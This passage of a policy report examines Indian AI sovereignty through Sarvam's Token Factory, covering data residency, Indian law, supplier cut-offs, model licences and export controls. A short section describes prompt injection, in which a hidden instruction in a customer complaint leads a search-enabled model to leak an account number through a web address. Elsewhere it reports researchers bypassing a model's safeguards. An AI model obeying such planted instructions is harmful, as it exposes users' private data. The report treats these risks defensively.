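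The argument about skill is that a country that only runs other people's models never learns to make its own, and has to wait for whatever foreign developers choose to release next. This is part of the reasoning behind Raghavan's warning about a "digital colony" and the mission's decision to pay for training. CSET gives the related example of Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, which markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments. Those governments can host the system at home, but they still depend on Chinese technology. Sarvam's catalogue includes Zhipu's GLM models.

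The cultural argument is weaker than it looks, because a model's cultural knowledge depends on its training data and testing rather than its developer's nationality. An Indian company that trained on mostly English text from the web could produce a model that knows little about village life in Odisha, and a foreign model fine-tuned well by Indian engineers might do better. Meinhardt and colleagues report that most efforts to localise AI still adapt American open-weight models, so a strict rule about origin would exclude much of what its supporters admire.

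The argument about skill is stronger, but it doesn't justify the word "only". It shows that India needs some people who can train models from scratch. It gives no reason to stop a hospital or bank from using a foreign model in the meantime, unless that use leaves Indian developers with too few customers.

### "It is a matter of degree, and it depends on the use"

CSET argues that policymakers need a vocabulary for "partial sovereignty", because countries control some layers of their AI and buy others. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that different goals call for different amounts of domestic capability. If both are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a service is sovereign before naming the goal and how the service will be used.

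Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the idea into a formula and apply it to India. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing power (C), control over models (M) and fit with local languages and values (N), and then take a weighted average:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights add up to 1.

Singh and Sengupta judge India to be stronger on data, computing power and norms than on models. They give no scores, but a hypothetical country with the same pattern might score 0.8 for data, 0.6 for computing power, 0.2 for models and 0.7 for norms. With equal weights, its overall score is 0.575. If models get a weight of 0.7 and the other three get 0.1 each, it falls to 0.35. The difference comes entirely from the weights, which are a political choice.

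The second half of their model deals with openness to foreign technology (O). The government tries to maximise

W = αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O),

where G is the benefit of openness, P is the exposure it brings, α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness, and λ is how much the government fears exposure. G grows more slowly as a country opens up, while P rises steadily. The best policy is to keep opening up until the next step would add as much risk as benefit, each weighted by how much the government cares about it.

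This is a sensible way to think about trade-offs, but it leaves out the relationship that matters most for Token Factory, which is the effect of openness on S. In the model, importing AI neither helps a country learn to build its own nor takes away customers who would have paid for domestic models. Sarvam's founders say that selling foreign models helps fund Indian ones, and a critic might fear that it will replace them, but the formula includes neither effect.

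### "Full sovereignty is impossible, so spread the risk"

Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), argue that almost no country could control the whole AI supply chain. It includes minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate several of these. Trying to control them all can waste public money on facilities that nobody uses. Tanner and colleagues therefore recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country finds out where it depends on others, fixes what it can afford to fix, and uses several suppliers with systems that make switching easy.

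Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to both Brookings and CEPS, and all four would benefit if governments stopped trying to replace foreign technology. Both institutions say donations did not influence the findings. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, reaches much the same conclusion as Brookings and CEPS. Its *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the capacity to choose and avoiding dependence that others can use for coercion.

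The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan takes this position in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), arguing that India needs to be the country "that cannot be switched off". He defines sovereignty as the ability to keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes. He argues that India should own enough of each layer that no single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can shut down a hospital, a court or a farm advice service. He still wants at least two credible Indian models by 2030, along with tested fallback systems for critical services.

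Urvashi Aneja cares more about bargaining power, and sees dependence as a problem when a country can't negotiate its terms. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026), she proposes that the government, one of India's largest buyers of AI, should refuse to buy systems that have not passed independent tests in Indian languages and conditions. She admits that the tests are immature. A review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models.

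Spreading risk across suppliers works only if they are unlikely to fail together. Token Factory's catalogue includes models from four Chinese developers, which helps if one of them goes bankrupt or changes its licence, but much less if the Chinese government restricts them all.

### A hospital chatbot and a military planning tool

A district hospital in Maharashtra might want a chatbot to tell patients, in Marathi, when clinics open and how to take their medicines. Data control matters a great deal because patients will mention their illnesses. So does the model's behaviour, because a wrong dose could kill someone. Continuity matters less because staff can answer the phone if the chatbot fails for a day. A locally hosted foreign model could be a good choice if it passed careful tests in Marathi and the operator kept the conversations private.

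Now suppose the army wants a tool that suggests how to move and supply troops. The data is secret, so the army probably can't use a service shared with other customers. The tool must also keep working during a war, when a foreign government is most likely to cut off supplies. Meinhardt and colleagues note that defence agencies often use systems disconnected from the provider's wider network for this reason. The weights that served the hospital well might be unacceptable here, even if they gave better answers than any Indian model.

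Even so, military use doesn't automatically require an indigenous model, although the government was reportedly considering a preference for one. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that armed forces can use outside models extensively if the state controls the system around them. The state would decide which tasks go to which model, when to change versions, what limits apply and what gets logged, and it would have final approval over any action. This protects better against a model acting on its own than against bad advice that looks sound, because the officer approving a plan may have no way to tell that the model's recommended route is wrong.

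The military case also shows the danger of averaging scores. In a weighted average, excellent data protection can make up for poor continuity. An army can't accept that trade-off, so it needs a minimum standard for each goal that matters to it and should reject any service that falls short on even one.

Neither the hospital nor the army has much reason to care whether India can build models, though the army has more, because in a long war it could need new versions that no foreign developer will supply. The hospital can reasonably ignore that goal. But if every hospital, bank and school does the same, Indian developers may have too few customers to survive, and India would lose an ability that none of those buyers meant to give up. That is the best argument for government funding of some model training.

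## Check where the data goes and who can read it

Suppose a bank in Chennai wants a model to summarise a customer's complaint, and the prompt includes the customer's name, account number and six months of transactions. The bank could send the prompt to DeepSeek's own service in China, to an American company such as OpenAI, or to Sarvam, which would run DeepSeek's weights in India.

Encryption protects the prompt on its way across the internet, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so whoever runs the model can read the text. The bank therefore depends on the provider's rules, its staff and the government it answers to.

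| | DeepSeek's own service | OpenAI's API | DeepSeek's weights run by Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the provider keeps the text | China | Usually the United States; eligible customers can choose India | India, though Sarvam's general terms allow transfers abroad |
| How long | No fixed limit | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, with exceptions | Sarvam's documents disagree |
| Training on the text | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer agrees | Sarvam's documents disagree |
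| Government with the most direct power to demand it | China | United States | India |

### The two foreign routes

In its 2025 privacy policies, DeepSeek told users that it stores their data in China and uses their prompts to improve its models. It later added a way to opt out. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and a foreign bank would probably never learn that anyone had asked for its prompts.

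In early 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Around the same time, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had passed the text of users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, without the users' consent. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped sending the prompts.

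An American API gives the bank clearer limits on how its data is kept and used. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. It has not trained on API data by default since 2023. Eligible customers can also apply for zero data retention. Mistral's *Zero data retention* defines this as the provider storing and logging nothing for longer than it needs to generate the answer.

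The exception for legal requirements can keep data in storage much longer than usual. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would normally have deleted, including those of many API customers. The order stayed in force until September. A bank in Chennai could have had summaries of its customers' complaints stored for months because of a lawsuit it had no part in. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

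Even if the text were stored in India, American courts could order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand it over. The 2018 CLOUD Act covers data that such a provider controls, wherever it keeps that data.

### Why the weights don't report back to DeepSeek

On the third route, DeepSeek receives no data from the weights themselves. A weights file holds only numbers and the labels the inference engine uses to place them, and the engine's arithmetic on those numbers cannot open a network connection. The model would work just as well if Sarvam ran it on offline machines, and DeepSeek would not know anyone was using it.

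The software around the weights could still send data out. Developers sometimes publish code with a model, and an operator who runs it without reading it gives it the same access as any other program on the server. Some older file formats for weights can also hide code that runs when someone opens the file. Even reputable inference engines may send data to their makers. By default, vLLM reports usage statistics such as the type of GPU and model, but not the prompts. An operator can deal with all of these risks by blocking outgoing connections from the GPU servers and checking the network logs for attempted connections.

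Connected tools are harder to control because many of them need outgoing connections. Suppose the bank lets the model search the web. The model writes a search request as text, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, carries it out. If the customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to visit a web address with the account number in it, the model may write that request and the harness may send it. This attack, called prompt injection, can work on models from any country, and hosting the model in Hyderabad doesn't stop it.

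### Sarvam's promises contradict each other

Sarvam doesn't appear to have published separate terms for Token Factory. Its general documents all predate the launch, and they conflict on what a bank would most want to know. In May 2026, its developer page, *Every API you need*, made the strongest promises. Its *Sarvam Trust Center*, a July page for customers' security teams, made promises that were nearly as firm. But its *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 29 July, gives the company much more freedom.

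| | Sarvam AI, developer page | Sarvam AI, Trust Center | Sarvam AI, privacy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Never on API inputs | Never to train models for other customers | On prompts and outputs, unless the user opts out |
| Keeping the text | Deleted after processing by default | Configurable | 30 days after last access by default |
| Sending it abroad | No | Only if the customer asks | Allowed, including to the United States and European Union |

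The policy is confusing even on its own, because the section on training is headed "Default Policy: Opt-In" but describes an opt-out. Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) adds that the company may restrict access to some products for people who refuse to let it train on their data.

A large bank can probably avoid most of this. The privacy policy doesn't cover content Sarvam processes for business customers such as enterprise accounts. Under the terms of service, a signed contract takes priority over everything else, so the bank's lawyers could write the developer page's promises into one. A programmer who signs up online and pays for credits is in a weaker position, because the policy expressly covers text users submit to Sarvam's APIs.

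Sarvam has also advertised that "100% of data stays in India", but its privacy policy lists American cloud services, analytics companies and "certain model providers" in Europe as possible recipients of data. Both could be true if the transfers concern only the website or other products. There is no evidence that Sarvam sends Token Factory prompts abroad or trains on them. But an ordinary customer would find it harder to hold the company to a slogan than to a contract. Sarvam could settle the matter by publishing one page of terms for Token Factory.

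Like Sarvam, the Indian host Krutrim allows some of its services to process data outside India under its *Terms and Conditions*.

### What an Indian address leaves unsolved

Even if every prompt stays in India, the bank has to trust its host. Sarvam AI keeps usage logs and technical data for a year. These don't necessarily contain the prompts, but they can show who used the service and when. If a user rates an answer, the company may also store the whole conversation as feedback.

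Sarvam AI lists isolation between customers as a default, and the bank should also ask whether that covers the cache of results from earlier prompts. If customers share a cache, one of them can guess the opening of another's prompt, send it, and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly, which suggests that somebody has already sent the same text. Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial APIs for this in 2025 and found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared cached prompts across customers.

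The location of the servers also doesn't determine which staff can read the data. Sarvam limits access to its live systems by role and reviews that access every quarter. It also lets enterprise customers hold their own encryption keys, so that "even we cannot see your data at rest". These keys protect data at rest, meaning stored files, but the server normally has to work with readable text while it answers a request.

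Sarvam promises to tell customers about a breach within two hours of discovering it, but compensation could be small. A bank would want to negotiate the clause in Sarvam AI's general terms that limits its total liability to ₹1,000 or what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. A firm that had spent ₹5 lakh in that period could recover at most ₹5 lakh, even if the leak cost it crores, unless it could prove something like gross negligence.

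The owner of the data centre matters as well. Sarvam has said that investors paid for Token Factory's chips, but not who owns the data centres that house them. The security tools on its Trust Center page include Azure Firewall Manager and Azure Monitor, both from Microsoft, so at least part of Sarvam's business seems to run on an American cloud. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists NVIDIA cloud software among the products Sarvam uses. Neither page shows that Token Factory prompts pass through American-run systems. If they did, keeping the data in India would offer limited protection. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

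Sarvam AI can also install its systems on a customer's own premises with no outside network connection, and it says it has done this for banks and government. That would remove most of the problems above, as long as the customer can run the machines securely. It isn't clear whether Sarvam supplies the Chinese models this way.

### Are stolen prompts for sale?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground markets now sell prompts, reasoning traces and responses from inference providers for about $1,000 per terabyte. They write that this data can reveal GitHub access tokens, browser cookies and the network addresses of banks' core systems. Venkatanarayanan works in security research and may well know these markets, but the article names no seller, buyer or provider. DeepSeek's exposed database shows that such logs can leak, but it isn't evidence that anyone sold them.

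At roughly four letters per token, a terabyte of English text is about 250 billion tokens. Sarvam reportedly handles more than 450 billion tokens a day on V4.1 Flash alone, or nearly two terabytes, though much of it must be the same text sent repeatedly. At the 2025 exchange rate, the price of $1,000 per terabyte for stolen text is about 35 paise per million tokens, a small fraction of the ₹14 that Sarvam charges to process the same amount of fresh input. If that price is right, most stolen text is nearly worthless, and buyers are probably searching it for the few passwords and keys that let them break into something.

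In the same article, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a recent report from Dragos, an American company that secures industrial systems, as evidence that inference providers have lost data and ignored customers' zero-retention settings. The second allegation is serious because customers have almost no way to tell from outside whether a provider has kept their data. But they give neither a title nor a link for the report, and don't say which providers Dragos meant. Until someone produces the details, the allegations are a reason to ask Sarvam for an independent audit of deletion, but not to assume that it breaks its promises.

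### What Indian law requires

Indian law does not generally require companies to keep personal data in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets them send it abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Under rules that MeitY issued in November 2025, the government can set conditions on giving such data to foreign states, and it can order companies it designates as especially significant to keep certain kinds of data in India.

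Most of the Act's duties do not take effect until May 2027, under the timetable published with those rules. From then on, the bank will have to protect personal data with reasonable safeguards, and will remain responsible when a contractor such as Sarvam processes the data for it. It will also have to report breaches to a new Data Protection Board and to the people affected. The maximum penalty for poor security is ₹250 crore.

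Sarvam's compliance claims are ahead of this timetable. Its developer page advertised "full DPDP compliance" (DPDP being the Act's initials), while its Trust Center more accurately listed compliance as "in progress". In its privacy policy, Sarvam also calls itself a "Significant Data Fiduciary" designated by the government under section 10 of the Act. That section doesn't take effect until May 2027 under the 2025 timetable, so it is unclear what Sarvam means. Such a designation adds legal duties and doesn't prove that a company's security is good.

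For now, older rules apply. Under the Information Technology Act, companies can owe compensation if they are negligent with sensitive data such as bank details. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, requires them to report serious incidents within six hours. The Reserve Bank of India has the strictest rule on location. Since 2018, it has required banks and payment companies to store payment data only in India and, if they process it abroad, to delete the foreign copy within a day. A prompt containing six months of transactions could fall under that rule, which gives the Chennai bank a much better reason to choose an Indian host than the general data law does.

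Indian hosting also makes it easier for the Indian government to get the text. Officials can order a company to intercept or decrypt information on grounds such as national security, and staff who refuse to help risk up to seven years in prison. Sarvam AI tells users that it will comply with requests from governments, courts and the police. The 2025 rules will also require companies to keep personal data and related logs for at least a year for certain state purposes, and it isn't clear how any host will reconcile that with a promise of zero retention. Being answerable to Indian authorities is normal and probably desirable for an Indian bank, but a journalist investigating the government might reasonably prefer a server in another country.

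### Do Indians pay twice for foreign AI?

Raghavan made two claims about data in the Bloomberg interview that Business Standard published. The first was that whenever someone uses a model "hosted on outside servers, data exfiltration is a possibility". This is true, but Sarvam's servers are also outside servers for the bank. The claim is a better argument for running a model on the bank's own machines than for using Token Factory.

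His second claim was that without local hosting, Indians "pay for the tokens and then double-pay with their own data". Whether they do depends on how they use the model. People with a free chatbot account provide data but pay nothing. Those who buy a personal ChatGPT subscription also provide training data, unless they turn training off in the settings. A business using OpenAI's API pays for the service, but OpenAI doesn't train on its data by default.

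Most Token Factory customers would otherwise use another company's API, so Raghavan's argument is weakest for the customers he is trying to win, at least when the alternative is OpenAI. It would be stronger for a firm that let its staff use DeepSeek's app. Under Sarvam's own privacy policy, a customer who has no enterprise contract and never opts out may also give up data on top of the fee, in this case to Sarvam in Bengaluru.

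That last difference matters if the worry is that Indian data enriches foreign developers. Even a provider that never trains on prompts learns which tasks customers bring and where its models fail. With local hosting, Sarvam gains that knowledge, rather than OpenAI or DeepSeek. This benefits Indian industry but gives the customer no extra privacy.

### The government's own use of foreign models

The government's position has been more consistent than the argument over Sarvam suggests. The finance ministry treated American and Chinese tools alike on 29 January 2025, when it told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices because they put confidential government data at risk. Reuters reported the note a week later, after officials confirmed it was genuine.

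Vaishnaw announced his plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers the next day. The two decisions are consistent, because both treat where prompts are sent as the problem. It is unclear whether the government ever opened such a service.

That autumn, officials were still worried that foreign companies could work out the government's priorities and timetables by analysing senior officials' questions to chatbots, a concern first reported by the Indian Express. In *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, Bordoloi (2025) imagined a defence official who repeatedly asks a chatbot about the range of hypersonic missiles and how long they would take to reach a certain country. Someone who saw only those questions could guess that India was planning such a missile and which country it might target. Removing names from the prompts would not help much, because the pattern of questions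 would still reveal the plan.

Krishnan said in November 2026 that departments use open-weight models, but he didn't name the departments or the models, so it is unclear whether any of the models are Chinese. According to webindia123, he said departments use such models because this "ensures" that "the data does not leak out of the country".

Open weights make it possible to keep data in the country, because they let the government choose who runs the model and where, but "ensures" is too strong. A department that used DeepSeek's own API in China, which also serves open-weight models, would be sending its prompts abroad. The government still has to run the model on servers it trusts, block unwanted connections and control what the logs keep. Krishnan called the government's systems "harness-based services", and the harness most needs checking because it controls which of the model's requests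 reach the outside world.

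## Check who can cut off the service

On 12 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, and it applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

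Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to trusted partners in cyber defence, came back first for a group of US organisations.

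Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes this as the first known case of the US applying export controls to a specific frontier model.

### What India lost and what Washington promised

India accounts for more use of Anthropic's Claude app than any country except the United States, with 5.8% of the total in November 2025, according to Anthropic. Even so, the order seems to have done little immediate damage. On 13 June, ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), a repost from The Hindu BusinessLine, reported no direct impact in India yet. Both models were three days old, so few companies can have come to depend on them. Anthropic's older models also kept working, so a software firm that had moved to Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

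The order alarmed people mainly as a precedent. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported proposals for a national AI fund of ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Others wanted India to embrace open-source and Chinese models, an approach similar to the Token Factory that Sarvam launched five months later. Rakshit Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, cited an Economic Times report that the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in India's AI strategy.

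Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, raised the matter in Washington. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him on 25 June as saying that if India is to use American AI in public services, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said US officials explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

That assurance is weak. Neither government appears to have published its terms, and Krishnan did not say what a country must do to count as a trusted partner or how it could lose that status. The controls were still in force when he reported the promise, so India had no access to either model at the time. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) describes a plan by ORF, an Indian think tank, for a "Trusted AI Corridor" that would give India access under agreed security conditions. This would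 be firmer, but it is only a proposal so far.

### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it never gave customers the weights. Customers used the model by sending requests to machines that Anthropic controlled, so a single decision cut off their access.

Sarvam runs its own copies of the models, so its copy of V4.1 Flash would keep working even if DeepSeek deleted the model from the internet or went bankrupt.

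TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. China could order Moonshot to take them down, and the United States could order Hugging Face to do the same. Either order would stop new downloads but not affect existing copies.

A careful host would keep copies of the weights in several places, along with the version of the software that runs them. Storing these copies is cheap. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), so they would fit on an ordinary portable hard disk.

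Anthropic's account of the June dispute contains some indirect evidence that such copies could be useful. In the company's tests, Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 and reproduced the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had an incentive to stress that Fable 5 was unexceptional at this task. But if the tests were fair, an Indian host with a copy of K2.7 could have offered a substitute for it.

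### What the licences allow

A developer that can't switch a model off may still be able to make running it illegal. Each model's licence sets out what Sarvam may do with it, and the terms vary more than the phrase "open-weight" suggests.

| Models | Licence | Limits on a large commercial host | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices when passing on copies |
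| DeepSeek, GLM | MIT for the developers' main recent releases | None | Keep the notice when passing on copies |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Apache 2.0 for earlier models of this size | None | Keep the notices when passing on copies |
| Gemma 4 31B | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices when passing on copies |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own, if it kept the terms of K3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year | Display the name above a much higher threshold |

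Apache 2.0 is the safest of these for a host. Its copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, and a host would lose rights mainly by suing someone for patent infringement over the licensed work, which ends the patent licence. *Sarvam 105b*, the American cloud company Vultr's guide to running the model, lists it under Apache 2.0. Google, by contrast, reserved the right to restrict use of Gemma 3 and earlier versions "remotely or otherwise" if it believed that someone had broken its terms.

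The MIT licence has no termination clause, but it also doesn't state how long it lasts. Under India's Copyright Act, a licence that doesn't specify its duration can expire after five years. No Indian court appears to have applied that rule to an open-weight model, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights at all. The risk is remote, but a bank planning to use one model for a decade should ask its lawyers about it.

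Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has the only serious commercial restriction. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million (about ₹176 crore at the 2025 exchange rate) in any 12 months. All of the company's revenue counts, so Sarvam's income from voice agents would bring it closer to the limit. Sarvam would exceed the limit if its investor HCLTech, which earns billions of dollars a year, counted as an affiliate. HCLTech's stake of roughly a tenth would not normally make the two companies affiliates, but that depends on how the licence defines the term.

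*Kimi's Tightrope*, from the newsletter Interconnected, calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that almost every company that resells models will need Moonshot's agreement. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot has sought up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. It also reports that Alibaba is preparing similar terms for Qwen3.8 Max, a larger model than the one Sarvam hosts. Sarvam has not said whether it has an agreement with Moonshot.

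K3's licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Several Indian payment and shopping apps are that large. It is unclear whether the rule applies to an app that only uses K3 through Sarvam.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. As Willison points out, its July 2025 licence for K2 added only the display rule to the standard MIT text, and the requirement for a separate agreement came a year later with K3. A developer normally can't impose new terms on weights it has already released under an irrevocable licence, but it can impose them on the next version.

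### New versions, repairs and chip software

Moonshot went from K2 to K3.1 Pro in about 16 months. A host that had stopped receiving Moonshot's weights in July 2025 could still run K2, but its customers would probably have left for a newer model. DeepSeek took less than six weeks to replace the first weights of V4.1 Flash with the October version that Sarvam now runs.

How a host can fix a fault depends on whether it is in the model or the inference engine. If a model is too easy to trick, its developer may fix it in the next release, and a host cut off from that release would have to retrain the model or put filters around it. Faults in the inference engine are easier to fix if the engine is open source. In 2025, the developers of vLLM fixed a flaw that could have let attackers run their own code on servers that used one optional component. Anyone can read and apply such a fix, or write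 their own if the original developers stop helping.

Nvidia keeps much of its GPU software closed, so customers depend on the company for many fixes and improvements. This affects Sarvam's own models as well as the foreign ones. Nvidia has described rewriting low-level code to make Sarvam's models run faster on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and Vultr's instructions for Sarvam 105B are written for eight Nvidia B200s and Nvidia's software. If Nvidia withdrew its support, software already on the servers would keep working, but it might not run the next generation of models well.

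A supplier could shut off cloud services faster than any other part of the system. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. Sarvam uses some Microsoft cloud tools, though it is not known whether Token Factory needs them. If the system that checks customers' keys ran on Azure, a similar decision could stop the service within minutes, even if all the GPUs and copies of the weights still worked.

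### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

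Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The draft probably changes nothing for the models Sarvam already has, because their weights are public. But it could affect future models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes one next year that uses a technology on the final list. Its weights would not yet be public, so the existing exemption might not cover them, and DeepSeek would probably need the simplified licence before publishing them. After that, Sarvam could download them. The licensing process might be quick, but it would let Chinese officials delay or refuse a release.

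China could restrict private help more easily than public weights. If Moonshot agreed to send Sarvam unpublished code or engineers to make Kimi run faster, that help would not be public technology, and China could require an ordinary licence for it if it were on the list.

The draft is also awkward for India's concern about data. Indians could still send their prompts to a restricted model in China through its API, but China would control the export that would let them run the same model in India.

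There is no sign yet that Chinese developers have stopped publishing model weights. DeepSeek released its revised V4.1 Flash weights the day after the draft appeared, and Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November, after the registration rule was announced. Neither release shows how the rules will work in practice, because the models may not use any listed technology or the developers may have registered in advance.

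### Could India or the United States ban Chinese models?

India has no known general ban on running Chinese models, and one is unlikely soon because the government has defended Token Factory. But the government can act quickly. Since 2020 it has blocked hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, under a section of the Information Technology Act that covers threats to sovereignty and security. It could also restrict Chinese models without banning them, for example by asking critical sectors to prefer Indian ones, as officials were reportedly considering in early November. Sarvam would then lose some customers for foreign models and probably gain others for its own.

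A US ban would affect an Indian host only indirectly. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would keep AI from China and a few other countries out of federal agencies, but it wouldn't restrict a company in Bengaluru. The US also put Zhipu, the developer of GLM, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts the supply of American technology to Zhipu but doesn't prohibit anyone from running Zhipu's weights.

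Financial sanctions would be more dangerous, especially under Moonshot's licence. Interconnected warned of new risks of a US ban when it reviewed the K3 licence. A host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue has a continuing relationship with the developer, unlike one that downloads free weights. If the US sanctioned Moonshot, American suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft might hesitate to deal with a company that was still paying it. Sarvam would then have to choose between Kimi and its chip supplier, and would probably drop Kimi.

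### Where the chips come from

Sarvam has not said who made or supplied Token Factory's GPUs. They are very probably Nvidia's, because the two companies have worked closely on Sarvam's models. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. Nvidia says its data-centre partners in India include Yotta, Larsen & Toubro and E2E Networks.

India can currently buy these chips fairly freely. The main US controls on advanced GPUs require a licence for exports to China and a list of other countries that doesn't include India. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that in 2025 by leaving India outside the group of countries with the easiest access, but the Commerce Department rescinded the rule before it took effect, TechRepublic reported.

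The rule would have limited a country in India's position to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with some ways to obtain more. NVIDIA says Yotta's cloud has over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which are much more powerful than H100s. Yotta alone could have used up most or all of India's allowance, according to a rough estimate from the chips' published speeds.

Another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend US export controls to chips used over the internet. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was still pending in the Senate in June. It would matter most to an Indian company that rents GPUs in another country, which is a good reason to use GPUs in Hyderabad rather than Virginia.

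GPUs that have already arrived are hard to take back. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, a hidden way to disable them remotely. Some members of Congress want exporters to build location checks into chips, which would help catch smugglers but also give Washington more information about every buyer.

### Three shocks

Whether Token Factory could survive a cut-off depends on which supplier stops cooperating and for how long. The table below assumes that Sarvam has safe copies of all its weights, can run its control systems without foreign cloud services, and has any agreement it needs for Kimi. All entries after the first day are estimates.

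| Shock | After a day | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US bars foreigners from American models | All eight text models | All eight, with no newer Gemma | All eight, with Gemma 4 badly dated |
| China halts releases of new weights | All eight | All eight, unless Moonshot withdraws its consent for Kimi | All could still run, but most customers would want newer models from elsewhere |
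| The US halts GPU sales to India | All eight | All eight, on at least 90% of today's GPUs | Mainly the smaller models, on at least 75% of today's GPUs |

**A US model ban** would barely affect the catalogue, because Gemma is the only American text model in it and Sarvam has the weights. The harder problem would be a rush of new customers. If India uses three trillion tokens a day, in line with Kumar's rough figure, and imports two-thirds of them, replacing those imports would give Sarvam more than four times the traffic it reportedly handles on V4.1 Flash, on top of its current load. Sarvam could not absorb that in a day, and probably not in a year without many more GPUs. Some of the new customers would also get worse results. TechRepublic found that India had fewer proven domestic alternatives in frontier cybersecurity, advanced coding and scientific work than in ordinary commercial uses.

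**If Chinese releases stopped**, nothing would happen on the first day, and customers with simple, stable tasks might not notice for years. A bank that uses V4.1 Flash to summarise complaints could keep using it, since complaints won't become much harder to summarise. Programmers would leave much sooner, because they gain more from each new model. Sarvam could replace some of the Chinese models with open-weight ones from the United States or Europe, or with its own trillion-parameter model if that turns out well. After three years Sarvam would still have a catalogue, though it would probably look quite different.

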